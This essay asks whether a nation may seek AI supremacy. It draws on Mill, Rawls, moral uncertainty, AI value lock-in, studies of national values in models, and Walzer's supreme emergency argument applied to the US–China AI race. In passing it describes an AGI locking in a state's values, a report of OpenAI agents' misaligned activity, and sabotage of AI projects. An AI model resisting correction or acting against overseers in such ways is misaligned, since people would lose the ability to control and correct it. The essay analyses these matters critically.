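Liberals have argued before that they may rule other peoples for those peoples' good. John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", as long as it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. He thought some peoples could not yet benefit from free discussion, and that a wise ruler could prepare them for it.

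John Stuart Mill doubted that a democracy would govern another people well. *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) notes that British voters knew little about India and that British settlers could easily get their attention, while Indians could not. A government that answered to those voters would therefore tend to serve British interests. Mill preferred to leave India to trained officials who had no other task. Few people would now trust such officials as much as he did, but his objection to rule by a foreign electorate still holds. It applies directly to a United States with supremacy in AI, whose leaders would need the votes of Americans but not of the Kenyans affected by their decisions.

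Unlike Mill, today's advocates of a democratic victory do not call anyone a barbarian. Amodei says he admires the Chinese people, who suffer most from their government's repression and "have no voice" in what it does. That is a better reason for concern than any Mill gave. But a victory by the American coalition would not by itself give the Chinese people a voice, and it would leave them subject to a foreign power as well.

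John Rawls took a more tolerant view in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He argued that liberal countries should respect some nonliberal ones, which he called "decent" peoples. A decent people does not attack others, respects basic human rights, and consults the groups its members belong to, even if individuals do not have equal votes. His example was Kazanistan, an imaginary country where only Muslims can hold high office but people of other religions worship freely and the rulers listen to them. Rawls thought that outside pressure would cause bitterness, and that such a people should have the chance to reform in its own way.

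Critics reply that respecting Kazanistan's institutions does little for a Christian there who wants to run for president. They have a point, since Rawls's own theory of justice would give that person equal political rights at home. But liberal countries could help without seeking supremacy, by offering asylum or supporting local reformers. It is also unclear whether Rawls would have tolerated China under its current government. He denied toleration to "outlaw states", which wage aggressive war or violate basic rights, and he allowed force against them in grave cases. Yet even a good case for confronting one outlaw state would not justify gaining power over Kazanistan, or over democracies such as India and Norway.

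AI may weaken Rawls's argument, because he expected decent peoples to be able to change. In 2026 Amodei described the position, stronger than his own main proposal, that autocracy would no longer be acceptable once powerful AI existed. If a government can read every message and its robots never disobey, its citizens may lose any chance to reform it. Tolerating such a government would protect only its rulers. This is a strong reason to stop selling surveillance technology to autocrats and to help people escape them. It would justify overthrowing them only if their citizens were likely to end up freer and the war did not kill too many of them.

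Colonial history is a reason for caution about such promises. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers pledged to improve the "moral and material well-being" of Africans. King Leopold II of Belgium had promoted his Congo project as humanitarian, but he ran it on forced labour, and historians think that millions of people died. Democratic government in the ruling country was not enough to protect colonial subjects either. In 1943, a famine killed two to three million people in British-ruled Bengal. British ministers refused much of the shipping that officials in India requested for grain, and the people of Bengal could not vote them out of office.

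The cases differ in some ways. Racism and the profits of rubber and cotton drove much of European empire, whereas Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear a real dictatorship that already has powerful AI. Rule by outsiders has also sometimes ended well. The United States occupied Japan in 1945, after Japan had attacked it, and wrote most of a democratic constitution that the Japanese have kept. By the time the occupation ended in 1952, the United States wanted a willing ally against the Soviet Union and China, which gave it a good reason to return the country to the Japanese that a state with no rivals would not have.

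## May one nation set the values of AI that shapes everyone's future?

The Japanese have been free to amend their largely American-written constitution since 1952. If a state wrote its values into advanced AI that every country had to rely on, other peoples might never get the chance to change those values. The state's leaders would need to have good intentions and also be right about ethics, because nobody could correct them later.

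### Acting under moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral views are correct, as distinct from not knowing the facts. Someone can know how much pigs suffer on farms and still be unsure whether it is wrong to eat pork. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives three reasons for doubting one's own moral views: ethics is difficult, equally thoughtful people disagree about it, and people tend to be overconfident. In studies the book cites, people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Those studies tested factual beliefs, but people are probably at least as overconfident about ethics, where they seldom find out that they were wrong.

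The simplest response to moral uncertainty, following whichever view seems most likely, can rule out the option that seems best. For example, a doctor might have one dose of medicine for a human patient and a sick chimpanzee, and think it equally likely that chimpanzees matter a great deal and that they do not matter at all. Giving the whole dose to either one risks a grave wrong. Splitting it seems best, though it is slightly wrong on both views, and a doctor who followed only one view would never do it.

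MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore recommend maximising expected moral value (they call it "choiceworthiness"). The doctor rates each option under each moral view, multiplies each rating by the probability that the view is correct, and adds up the results. This works like expected value for ordinary risks, but it needs a common scale for comparing very different moral theories, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists. A theory that is almost certainly false can also dominate the sum if the stakes would be enormous were it true.

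*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an alternative that Nick Bostrom first suggested, the "moral parliament". Someone who is 60% confident in one moral view and 40% in another imagines a parliament with 60 delegates for the first and 40 for the second. The delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, which gives even a majority a reason to compromise. The option with the most votes then wins. A view gets no extra delegates for implying higher stakes. The drawback is that such a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

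### How AI could lock values in

Lock-in means fixing values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them. Rulers have long tried to do this. In 1209 Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350. William MacAskill gives this example in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), but he also explains that earlier attempts to control the future did not last because rulers died, their successors had different ideas, their subjects rebelled and foreign rivals interfered.

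Advanced AI might remove all of these obstacles. Barrett and Schmidt's *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2022) describes two ways this could happen. Dictators might use AI surveillance and longer lifespans to stay in power, or an extremely powerful AGI might keep whatever goals it started with. MacAskill made the second danger a main theme of *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

MacAskill's 2025 essay describes how a state that already dominates the world could make its constitution permanent. The state would train an AGI to enforce the constitution and build police and military robots that obey the AGI. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident could destroy them all. If the working systems drifted from their original goals, the state would reload an early copy to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret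 the American constitution. The state would not have to do all this at once, because a government that had secured its power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40.

The plan assumes that engineers can give an AGI goals that stay fixed, which nobody can yet do reliably. Even if they learn how, good motives will not remove the danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that the major powers might set up a world government to stop a race, and that its constitution could last an extremely long time because no other state would compete with it.

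Lock-in might also happen without a dominant state. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that MacAskill mixes up two processes: an immortal power taking over the world and forbidding dissent, and many groups competing until the values that spread best become the most common. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a third possibility, in which people use AI so often that its values influence theirs. The paper finds a risk of lock-in when the AI's values do not adapt as social norms change. So preventing any one nation from fixing the world's values would not by itself keep them open to change.

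### A worked example

Suppose a nation is 80% sure that its values are right. Locking them in is worth 100 if they are right and nothing if they are wrong, so its expected value is 0.8 × 100 = 80. The alternative is a plural order, in which several countries keep their own values and can learn from one another. Suppose this is worth 90 whether or not the nation's values are right. The nation should then choose the plural order, even though it thinks its own values are probably right.

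Now suppose the plural order has a 15% chance of collapsing, after which a rival locks in values that are worth nothing. The plural order's expected value falls to 0.85 × 90 = 76.5, so locking in, at 80, becomes the better choice. The two are equal when the chance of collapse is about 11%. Humility alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to lock in. The nation also needs to know whether the rival wants to lock in its own values, whether it could, and whether anyone would notice in time.

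The break-even chance also depends heavily on how sure the nation is:

| How sure the nation is of its values | Value of locking them in | Break-even chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 33% |
| 70% | 70 | 22% |
| 80% | 80 | 11% |
| 90% | 90 | 0% |

If the nation is overconfident and should be only 70% sure, the plural order is again the better choice, even with a 15% chance of collapse. When governments misjudge their own wisdom or their rivals' malice, they usually overestimate them, and both errors favour locking in their own values.

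Two assumptions in the example also favour locking in. The first is that the rival's values are worthless, although a nation that is only 80% sure of its own values should admit that the rival might be right. If the rival is right whenever the nation is wrong, the plural order is worth 79.5, almost as much as locking in. The second is that an attempt to lock in always succeeds. If the attempt has a 10% chance of failing and letting the rival win, its value falls from 80 to 72, which is less than the plural order's 76.5.

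If two rival countries are each 80% sure of values that the other rejects, each will see the other's ambitions as the main threat to an order in which different values coexist. A country that prepares to lock in its own values makes that order more likely to collapse and gives its rival a better reason to do the same.

A moral parliament reaches the same break-even point by bargaining. Suppose 80 delegates support the nation's values and 20 support the rival's. If each side votes to lock in its own values, the majority has an 80% chance of getting an outcome worth 100, so its expected value is 80, while the minority's is 20. Both sides would do better with a plural order worth 90. If the plural order were worth only 76.5, the majority would refuse it, but the delegates could still look for another compromise, such as permanently banning torture and leaving everything else open.

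### Whose values should AI follow?

Moral uncertainty alone gives a government a reason to take other moral views seriously, but not to let the people who hold them take part in the decision. The government could hold the whole debate in private, with imaginary delegates for Confucian and Islamic ethics, and then decide for people in China and Pakistan without asking them.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that designers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs can endorse. Because reasonable people disagree about morality, he thought designers should not try to find the one true moral theory and build it into AI. He considered three ways to find fair principles, none of which lets one government choose alone: starting from values that different traditions already share,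 such as human rights; asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance; and combining people's actual views by voting or similar methods.

Gabriel's approach would rule out some national values more firmly than others. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, and the Chinese diplomat P. C. Chang was among its main drafters. But eight states abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, and governments that praise the declaration still disagree about free speech and religious conversion. An AI system that followed only what everyone accepted would have little guidance on such issues.

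Barrett and Schmidt (2024) argue in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* that people who are unsure about morality have reason to favour laws they can justify to others, though they allow for exceptions. This seems about right for AI. A state may sometimes have to act on values that others reject, for example to stop a massacre, but it needs a much stronger justification to make those values permanent.

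### A long reflection

Toby Ord and MacAskill would postpone the largest choices. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and then spend a long time working out what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill supports a similar "long reflection", in which people could debate the question freely and societies could try different ways of living.

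In the worked example, if people eventually learned through reflection which values were right and adopted them, the plural order would be worth up to 100 instead of 90. At 100, it would be worth keeping if its chance of collapse were below 20%. That assumes people would reflect well and agree on the answer. Societies have improved their morals before. Almost every government allowed slavery in 1750, and none does now. But such progress took a long time and needed people who were free to object.

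Hanson replied in 2021 that only a very strong world government could stop everyone from making irreversible choices for so long, and that it might never give up its power. MacAskill admits that preventing lock-in may require locking in a few institutions. Forethought's *Better Futures* suggests "explicitly temporary commitments" as one way to keep options open. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 shows that rivals can sometimes postpone a dispute. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and the United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of those claims. These nine countries and three others agreed to leave ownership unresolved. However, they had less to lose than countries competing over AI, because they did not expect control of Antarctica to bring control of the world.

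### American and Chinese visions for AI

A plural order will be hard to maintain if the two leading countries want very different things from AI. In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Bill Drexel argues that the United States and China do, comparing them in four areas: the conduct of war, the power of the state, human genetics and catastrophic risks. In his account, China is building and exporting tools for surveillance and censorship, and he fears what it would do with AI-driven genetics, given its record of reproductive control. He finds that the United States has a fairly clear position on keeping human judgement in warfare, but no comparable idea of how AI could strengthen democracy.

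Drexel rates the chance of cooperation as low on war and genetics, negligible on state power and slightly better on catastrophic risks. He thinks even near-equality with an uncooperative China would lead to a race to the bottom in ethical standards. He therefore wants the United States to pursue "decisive technical superiority".

A year later, in a June 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Drexel was less interested in superiority. He still wanted America to lead, but called the focus on a winner-takes-all race mistaken. He gave more weight to "encoded values", the ethics that designers build into a technology, and to international rules that rivals might eventually accept. His best example is the internet. American engineers designed it to resist central control, yet China turned its part into a tool for surveillance and censorship, with help from American companies. He added that American AI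 may already be weakening democracy at home through deepfakes and political manipulation.

If Drexel is right about the internet, the country that invents a technology does not determine which values the technology will serve. An American victory in the AI race might not spread American values unless the government deliberately promoted them. Drexel proposes a national council to work out what democratic AI is for. Americans may reasonably do that for themselves and offer the results abroad. A Kenyan ministry that can choose between American, Chinese and French systems can still decide which values to adopt. It would lose that choice if the United States gained enough power to remove the alternatives.

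### Do models have the values of the country that made them?

Some officials fear that Chinese AI will spread Chinese values, and Chinese regulations do require AI to "uphold core socialist values". Early research seemed to support this fear. In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that two American models gave individualist answers and two Chinese models gave collectivist ones, but they compared the models' answers only with those of 30 Chinese students.

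Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, using ten models from each country. They gave the models 36 statements about moral concerns such as loyalty and equality, and 19 questions about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are ever justifiable. They asked everything in both English and Chinese. In some runs they told the models they were Chinese, in others that they were American, and in the rest they didn't mention nationality. Each model answered 20 times under each condition. They compared the answers with those of about 1,000 people for the statements and 5,200 for the questions, roughly half of them from each country.

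Every model answered more like Americans than like Chinese people on both surveys. On the 19 questions, where similarity was measured from −1 to 1, the models' answers averaged 0.30 closer to Americans' answers. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese or giving the model a Chinese identity narrowed the gap only slightly. The 36-statement questionnaire is a weaker test, because even the average Chinese person's answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to other Chinese people's. But all 20 models leaned substantially further towards the Americans than the average Chinese person did.

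Other recent studies agree that a model's origin matters less than one might expect:

- *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that Chinese models matched American culture better than American models did, whether the questions were in English or Chinese.
- *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for their positions on contested UN resolutions, without giving them a country to represent. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, the United States was the one furthest from the American models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet.
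- *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models with people on ten basic values. Models of different origins clustered together at the edge of the human range, and their values were more uniform than those of any human population.

The UN result may reflect the wording of the resolutions more than foreign policy. Most resolutions use humanitarian language, which models tend to endorse, while governments also consider their own interests.

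There is contrary evidence on politics. In a 2026 study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe well-known political figures, measured how favourable the descriptions were, and concluded that models reflect the ideology of their creators. *Echoes of Power* (2025) found that American and Chinese models were often noncommittal on geopolitical questions, with subtle differences in wording. The results are easier to reconcile if companies and regulators care more about a model's answers about Xi Jinping than its answers about divorce. When DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, for instance, it refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre.

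These studies mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier, and a model's survey answers may not predict what an AI agent does with real power. Still, the studies suggest that a country that built the best AI would not automatically spread its national values to the rest of the world. Today's models share a narrow range of values, probably because they learned from similar, largely English text and through similar training methods. No electorate chose these values. Companies can change them through further training, and a state with AI supremacy could make companies do so. Whichever country led, someone would still have to decide what values AI should have.

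### Is humility just another value?

A devout believer may regard doubt about God's law as a fault, and a government may regard national confidence as a virtue. Both can object that asking them to be humble imposes a liberal value. This is partly true, because a plural order does restrict people who think everyone must obey their values. But the argument from uncertainty applies to anyone who admits they might be wrong, and few governments can honestly deny that they might be. Even the Chinese Communist Party formally declared in 1981 that the Cultural Revolution had been a grave error.

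People can also have reason not to impose their values even when they are confident in them. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) imagines sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with several passengers who all want the window open. Someone strong enough to keep it shut may still have a moral reason to respect their wishes. Bostrom uses the example to discuss how humanity should treat possible advanced civilisations elsewhere, but it fits relations between countries better.

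The philosopher Elizabeth Harman objects that moral uncertainty does not excuse people who act on false views. Hitler, for example, would be to blame even if he was certain he was right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord agree that certainty is no excuse, but think people can deserve credit for hedging after doing their best to find the truth. By that standard, a government that fixed its values for the whole world without seriously consulting other traditions would have no excuse if its values turned out to be wrong.

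Some values deserve confidence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord themselves say it is reasonable to be highly confident that killing innocent people is normally wrong, and nobody needs a long reflection to reject slavery. The German constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would weaken its protection of human dignity, and this does not seem arrogant. If a nation is 99% sure of a basic right, the worked example supports locking it in, unless a plural order could protect it just as well.

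A nation's values include many judgements about property, religion, families, animals and much else. If there are 20 independent judgements and each is 98% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The American constitution of 1787 contained admirable ideas about limited government, but it barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. If Madison, who owned slaves, had left an AGI to enforce his understanding of the document, Americans might have been stuck with his mistakes permanently.

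Finally, a government that refuses to choose values for AI is still making a choice, because it leaves the decision to companies, rivals or whatever text the models learned from. It shares responsibility for the result. People can correct a wrong choice only if the chosen values have not been made permanent. MacAskill sees why leaving the future open might look reckless, since a democrat would not want to risk a later fascist takeover, but a fascist could use the same argument against democracy. A government can help prevent anyone, itself included, from making their values permanent. If it enforced such a ban alone, every other country would have to trust it to obey the ban too.

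## Does the threat of losing justify an all-out race?

A government that expects a rival to overpower it within a few years may say that it has no time to consult other countries about values, or to ask whether they accept the risks. It can concede every objection to AI supremacy and still argue that a worse danger overrides them for now. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* gives the best-known account of when such an argument from emergency succeeds, using Britain's decision to bomb German cities as its main example.

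### Britain in 1940

When France surrendered in June 1940, Britain had no army left on the continent. In July, Churchill wrote that only an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers" could bring Hitler down. The bombers flew at night and usually missed. An official study in August 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. A city was easier to hit than a factory, and in February 1942 the air force made the morale of German civilians its main target. By the end of the war, Allied bombs had killed at least 300,000 people in Germany, most of them civilians.

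Walzer thinks soldiers may not aim at civilians, who have done nothing to lose their right to life. He allows an exception in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". An imminent danger is real, close and leaves no other way to fight. Most wars don't meet the second condition, because the losing side gives up land or influence but its people go on with their lives. A Nazi victory would have met it, because it would have brought slavery and mass murder to most of Europe.

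As Bellamy (2004) explains in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Walzer excuses Britain's bombing of German cities from 1940 until 1942. By then the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war and the German army had suffered its first defeats, so Britain had other ways to win. Most of the killing came later, and Walzer condemns the raids on Dresden in February 1945, which killed up to 25,000 people when Germany had nearly lost. He thinks that even the leaders who ordered the bombing in 1940 did wrong, although they had to do it. He approves of Britain's refusal to honour Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, after the war.

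John Rawls adopted the exception in *The Law of Peoples*. He thought the bombing might have been justifiable from the fall of France until late 1941, when the Soviet army had clearly held off the first German attack, or perhaps until the battle of Stalingrad. In his view, Nazism threatened civilised life everywhere and the future of constitutional democracy, not only Britain's survival. He denied that the United States ever faced such an emergency in its war with Japan.

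### Objections to the exception

C. A. J. Coady argues in *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency* (2004) that Walzer's supreme emergency exception favours states, because Walzer denies it to terrorist groups even though a people without a state can also face destruction. Coady thinks that extending the exception to such groups would be disastrous, and that it is better to give it up. He also expects leaders to misuse it, since almost every government in a serious war thinks its own cause is desperate. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends the exception as "tightly cabined". The abuse of a doctrine does not refute it, as Stimson (2026) says of just war theory in general in *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory*, but the likelihood of abuse is still a reason not to announce an exception in advance.

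Igor Primoratz, in "Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster" (2011), finds Walzer's supreme emergency exception too wide. Walzer starts from Nazism, a threat to most of Europe, but extends the exception to any single political community that faces destruction. A community can lose its independence while its people survive. Primoratz would allow an exception only to prevent the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land.

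Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, asks whether a society's enemies could also appeal to supreme emergency, and whether the stakes have to be the end of a society or of a whole civilisation. He reads Walzer as thinking aloud about what happens when the stakes are so high that the normal conditions for restraint have failed, rather than proposing a change to the laws of war.

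Bellamy rejects the exception altogether. One of his objections is that Britain was partly responsible for its lack of alternatives. The British air force had favoured bombing cities since 1918, and Hugh Trenchard, its first head, complained after the First World War only that he had lacked the resources to destroy Germany's industrial centres. In the early 1930s another officer, John Slessor, argued for attacking an enemy army's supply lines instead, a method that worked very well before the Normandy landings in 1944. If Slessor had been in charge, Churchill would have had more options in 1940. Bellamy also doubts that the bombing helped, since German production more than tripled between February 1942 and July 1944.

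The philosopher Brian Orend replies that a government would be irresponsible if it let its people be massacred to keep the rules. Bellamy agrees that a government facing such a threat may fight much harder than usual. He thinks it may bomb military targets even where many civilians will die as a side effect, but it may not aim at the civilians.

### Emergency arguments for racing

American advocates of racing often describe the danger in similar terms. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). Nine days later, the columnist Marc Thiessen wrote in the Washington Post that the AI race is as consequential as the nuclear arms race was, but that "the danger of falling behind is far more severe" (Thiessen, 2026, *The AI danger that matters most?*). *AI is America’s strategic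 asset China plans to dominate*, in the Washington Examiner, describes steps a country might take in normal times to limit a dangerous technology, then says, "Those normal times are gone."

None of these passages mentions Walzer. He wrote his conditions for the killing of civilians in war, and applying them to an AI race is an interpretation he might not accept. But these arguments have the same form as his, because they rest on the idea that a terrible and approaching danger overrides the caution that would usually be right.

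Some of the people who make this argument would profit from a race. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The investor Marc Andreessen cited the threat from China in an essay opposing AI safety regulation. Their financial interest is a reason to check each of the conditions separately, though it does not make them wrong.

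### How grave is the danger?

Losing markets or prestige to China would be disappointing, but it would not be an emergency. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, by McDonald and Burrows, criticises the habit of calling second place an "existential strategic defeat" and argues that using AI widely matters more than having the most powerful model.

A decisive strategic advantage for China would be much more serious, because it could permanently end American independence. That would probably meet Walzer's standard, which is concerned with the survival of political communities. It might meet Rawls's, since the future of democracy would be at stake. It would not meet Primoratz's unless the Chinese government also intended to kill or expel a people.

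This is a danger only if China would seek and use that kind of power. According to Brookings, Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and government rather than to build AGI. But China's armed forces also want AI for attack and defence, and a government can change its goals when a new weapon becomes available. Even so, the case for an AI emergency is based on what China might do with a system it does not have, whereas Britain in 1940 faced an enemy that had just conquered France.

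### How close is it?

China is currently behind the United States. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, put the gap at "maybe" three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a 2026 hearing that it was about seven months (AEI). These figures come from public comparisons, but Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that China also has models it does not make public, so the true gap may be smaller or larger.

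A gap of a few months is small enough to worry about. The Washington Times argued in June 2026 that with so small a lead, American hesitation gives China a strategic advantage. But Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, thinks the lead should be measured in computing power rather than in models. The American advantage is larger there, and he estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. More chips let a country run more experiments and more copies of its AI. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally good.

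In his example, China has 1 unit of computing power, the United States has 9, and China spends half of its unit on research. An American company could match that research with 0.5 units, leaving the United States 8.5 for other work, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. If four American companies each matched it separately, the ratio would fall to 14. The advantage would also shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

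Parrack concludes that the United States can safely slow its research while still using AI widely. By his figures, the American position is more like Britain's in 1943 than in 1940, when Britain was at risk of defeat.

The strongest reply is that waiting for the danger to become visible would be fatal. Thiessen writes that during the Cold War, the United States could always close a missile gap by building more missiles. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who thinks AI is different because better AI helps to build better AI, so a lost lead can be "never recoverable".

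He is partly right. Suppose two countries follow the same path of progress, one of them six months behind. The gap stays at six months, but what it is worth depends on how fast AI is improving:

| Time for AI capability to double | How many times more capable the leader is |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 64 |

If AI research sped up as in the last row, a short delay could become a decisive disadvantage. But the loss would be permanent only if the country behind also couldn't move faster than the leader did, whether by copying published methods, stealing the leader's models or using more chips. At 1.9 times the leader's speed, it would make up six months in a little under seven (6 ÷ 0.9). This is optimistic, since a country with worse AI would do its research more slowly, and seven months might be too long during an intelligence explosion. Still, the United States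 has nine times the computing power and is better placed to recover a lost lead, so China has more reason to fear falling behind for good.

Walzer allows a state to go to war before it is attacked if the enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing to do it, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. Brose's argument addresses only the risk of waiting. If that were enough, the emergency would have begun when AI research started to speed up, and it would continue whether the United States was ahead or behind. Walzer's excuse is supposed to lapse when the danger recedes, but an excuse based only on the risk of waiting would never lapse.

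### Is racing the last resort, and would it work?

Diplomacy has barely started. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue agreed during Xi Jinping's visit in September lets the two governments exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. China is partly responsible, because its foreign ministry dismissed calls to slow frontier models that same month. But the ministry was rejecting a public appeal from American executives, not a formal offer of mutual limits with inspections. Hal Brands argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* that any American pause should come with a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint. A government that has not made that effort cannot claim that racing is its last resort.

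Bellamy's history of the air force suggests that the case for racing also depends on whether the government has prepared alternatives. Better security against theft, inspection technology and defences against cyberattack would all give American leaders more options if China did pull ahead. If a government neglected these for years and then said racing was its only option, it would be partly to blame for the emergency.

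An emergency measure also needs a reasonable chance of averting the danger. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as spies can copy the technology. Haste can also cause delays, so a steadier pace might be just as fast. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and the company has warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents.

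Even a successful race might replace one threat to survival with another. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials who share the attitude of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. (Wang is the Alexandr Wang of the newspaper advertisement, which appeared two months before this paper warned against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence.) Someone may choose to die for a cause, but a leader who claims to be saving a community can hardly do so by accepting a large risk that everyone in it will die.

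### Who pays for the emergency?

Most people whom an AI race endangers belong to neither side, unlike German civilians in 1940, who belonged to the country threatening Britain. A closer precedent is Britain's treatment of Norway, which was neutral when Churchill proposed in December 1939 to mine its waters to stop iron ore from reaching Germany. He argued that the letter of the law must not obstruct its defenders "in supreme emergency", and that "small nations must not tie our hands". Britain had not yet lost a major battle. It laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany, which had already planned its invasion, attacked Norway the next day.

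In one respect, though, racing is easier to excuse than bombing cities. Under the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, an act with a good aim may be permissible despite foreseen harm, if the harm is not the means to the aim and is not out of proportion to it. The British bombers meant to terrorise civilians, whereas a government that races for AI does not want anyone to die in an accident. Bellamy would therefore ask whether the danger is proportionate. Walzer adds that good intentions are too easy a standard, and that soldiers must accept some risk to themselves to spare civilians. By that reasoning, a racing state should accept disadvantages such as a slower launch or a smaller lead to protect outsiders.

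The doctrine is less useful for defending supremacy itself. The United States would make itself safe by gaining power over China, so it could not call that power a side effect. It might defend that power as a response to a threat. But it would also gain power over Kenya and Brazil, which threaten nobody, and an emergency with China would give it no reason to keep its power over them if there were any way to give it up.

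### The same excuse for the country behind

Waldron's question about a society's enemies matters here because if fear of domination can excuse a race, it might also excuse an attack on the country that is racing. Anthony Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that a country falling behind would see "an existential threat" and recognize that the race could end only with its own loss of power.

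Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any state that makes a bid for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction". The rivals might begin with spying, then secretly spoil the training of a model, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this threat already exists and could prevent a race, much as the fear of retaliation has prevented nuclear war. To make this deterrence safer, they recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and letting rivals inspect projects.

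Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three claims, each of which assumes the ones before it:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (about 70% likely).
- China will then attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (60%).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

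The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney gives reasons on both sides. China would fear retaliation, and there is no clear point at which a project becomes intolerable. But the United States has overthrown foreign governments before, and it is hard to imagine any promise it made before gaining supremacy still binding it afterwards.

China could morally defend an attack with the same argument used to defend an American race. The threat to China would be as grave, since it would also face a permanent loss of independence, and it would be closer, because China is the country behind. Sabotage that corrupted a training run would kill nobody and might also protect the rest of the world from an accident, so it would be much easier to justify than bombing a city, and perhaps easier to justify than racing.

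The case for an attack weakens as the harm it would do increases. Delaney's list of possible actions includes assassinating AI researchers, who are civilians, and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy its electronics. The nuclear explosion would cut power to hospitals and water pumps across a continent, and would be hard to excuse even in extreme danger if milder sabotage were still possible.

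Preventive attacks also have a poor record. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States held back, China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the disaster those officials feared did not happen. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret weapons programme. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike can make states quick to fire in a crisis even when the fear is unfounded.

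An American official who accepts the emergency argument for racing therefore has to accept a similar argument for Chinese sabotage, or explain the difference. Claiming that America has better intentions would not persuade Chinese leaders, and a rule that lets each side judge its own intentions would excuse both the race and the sabotage.

### Sabotage under a treaty

A shared rule might do better. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Article 12 of the treaty allows "Protective Actions" against a state or group when there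 is credible evidence that it is breaking the ban. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware.

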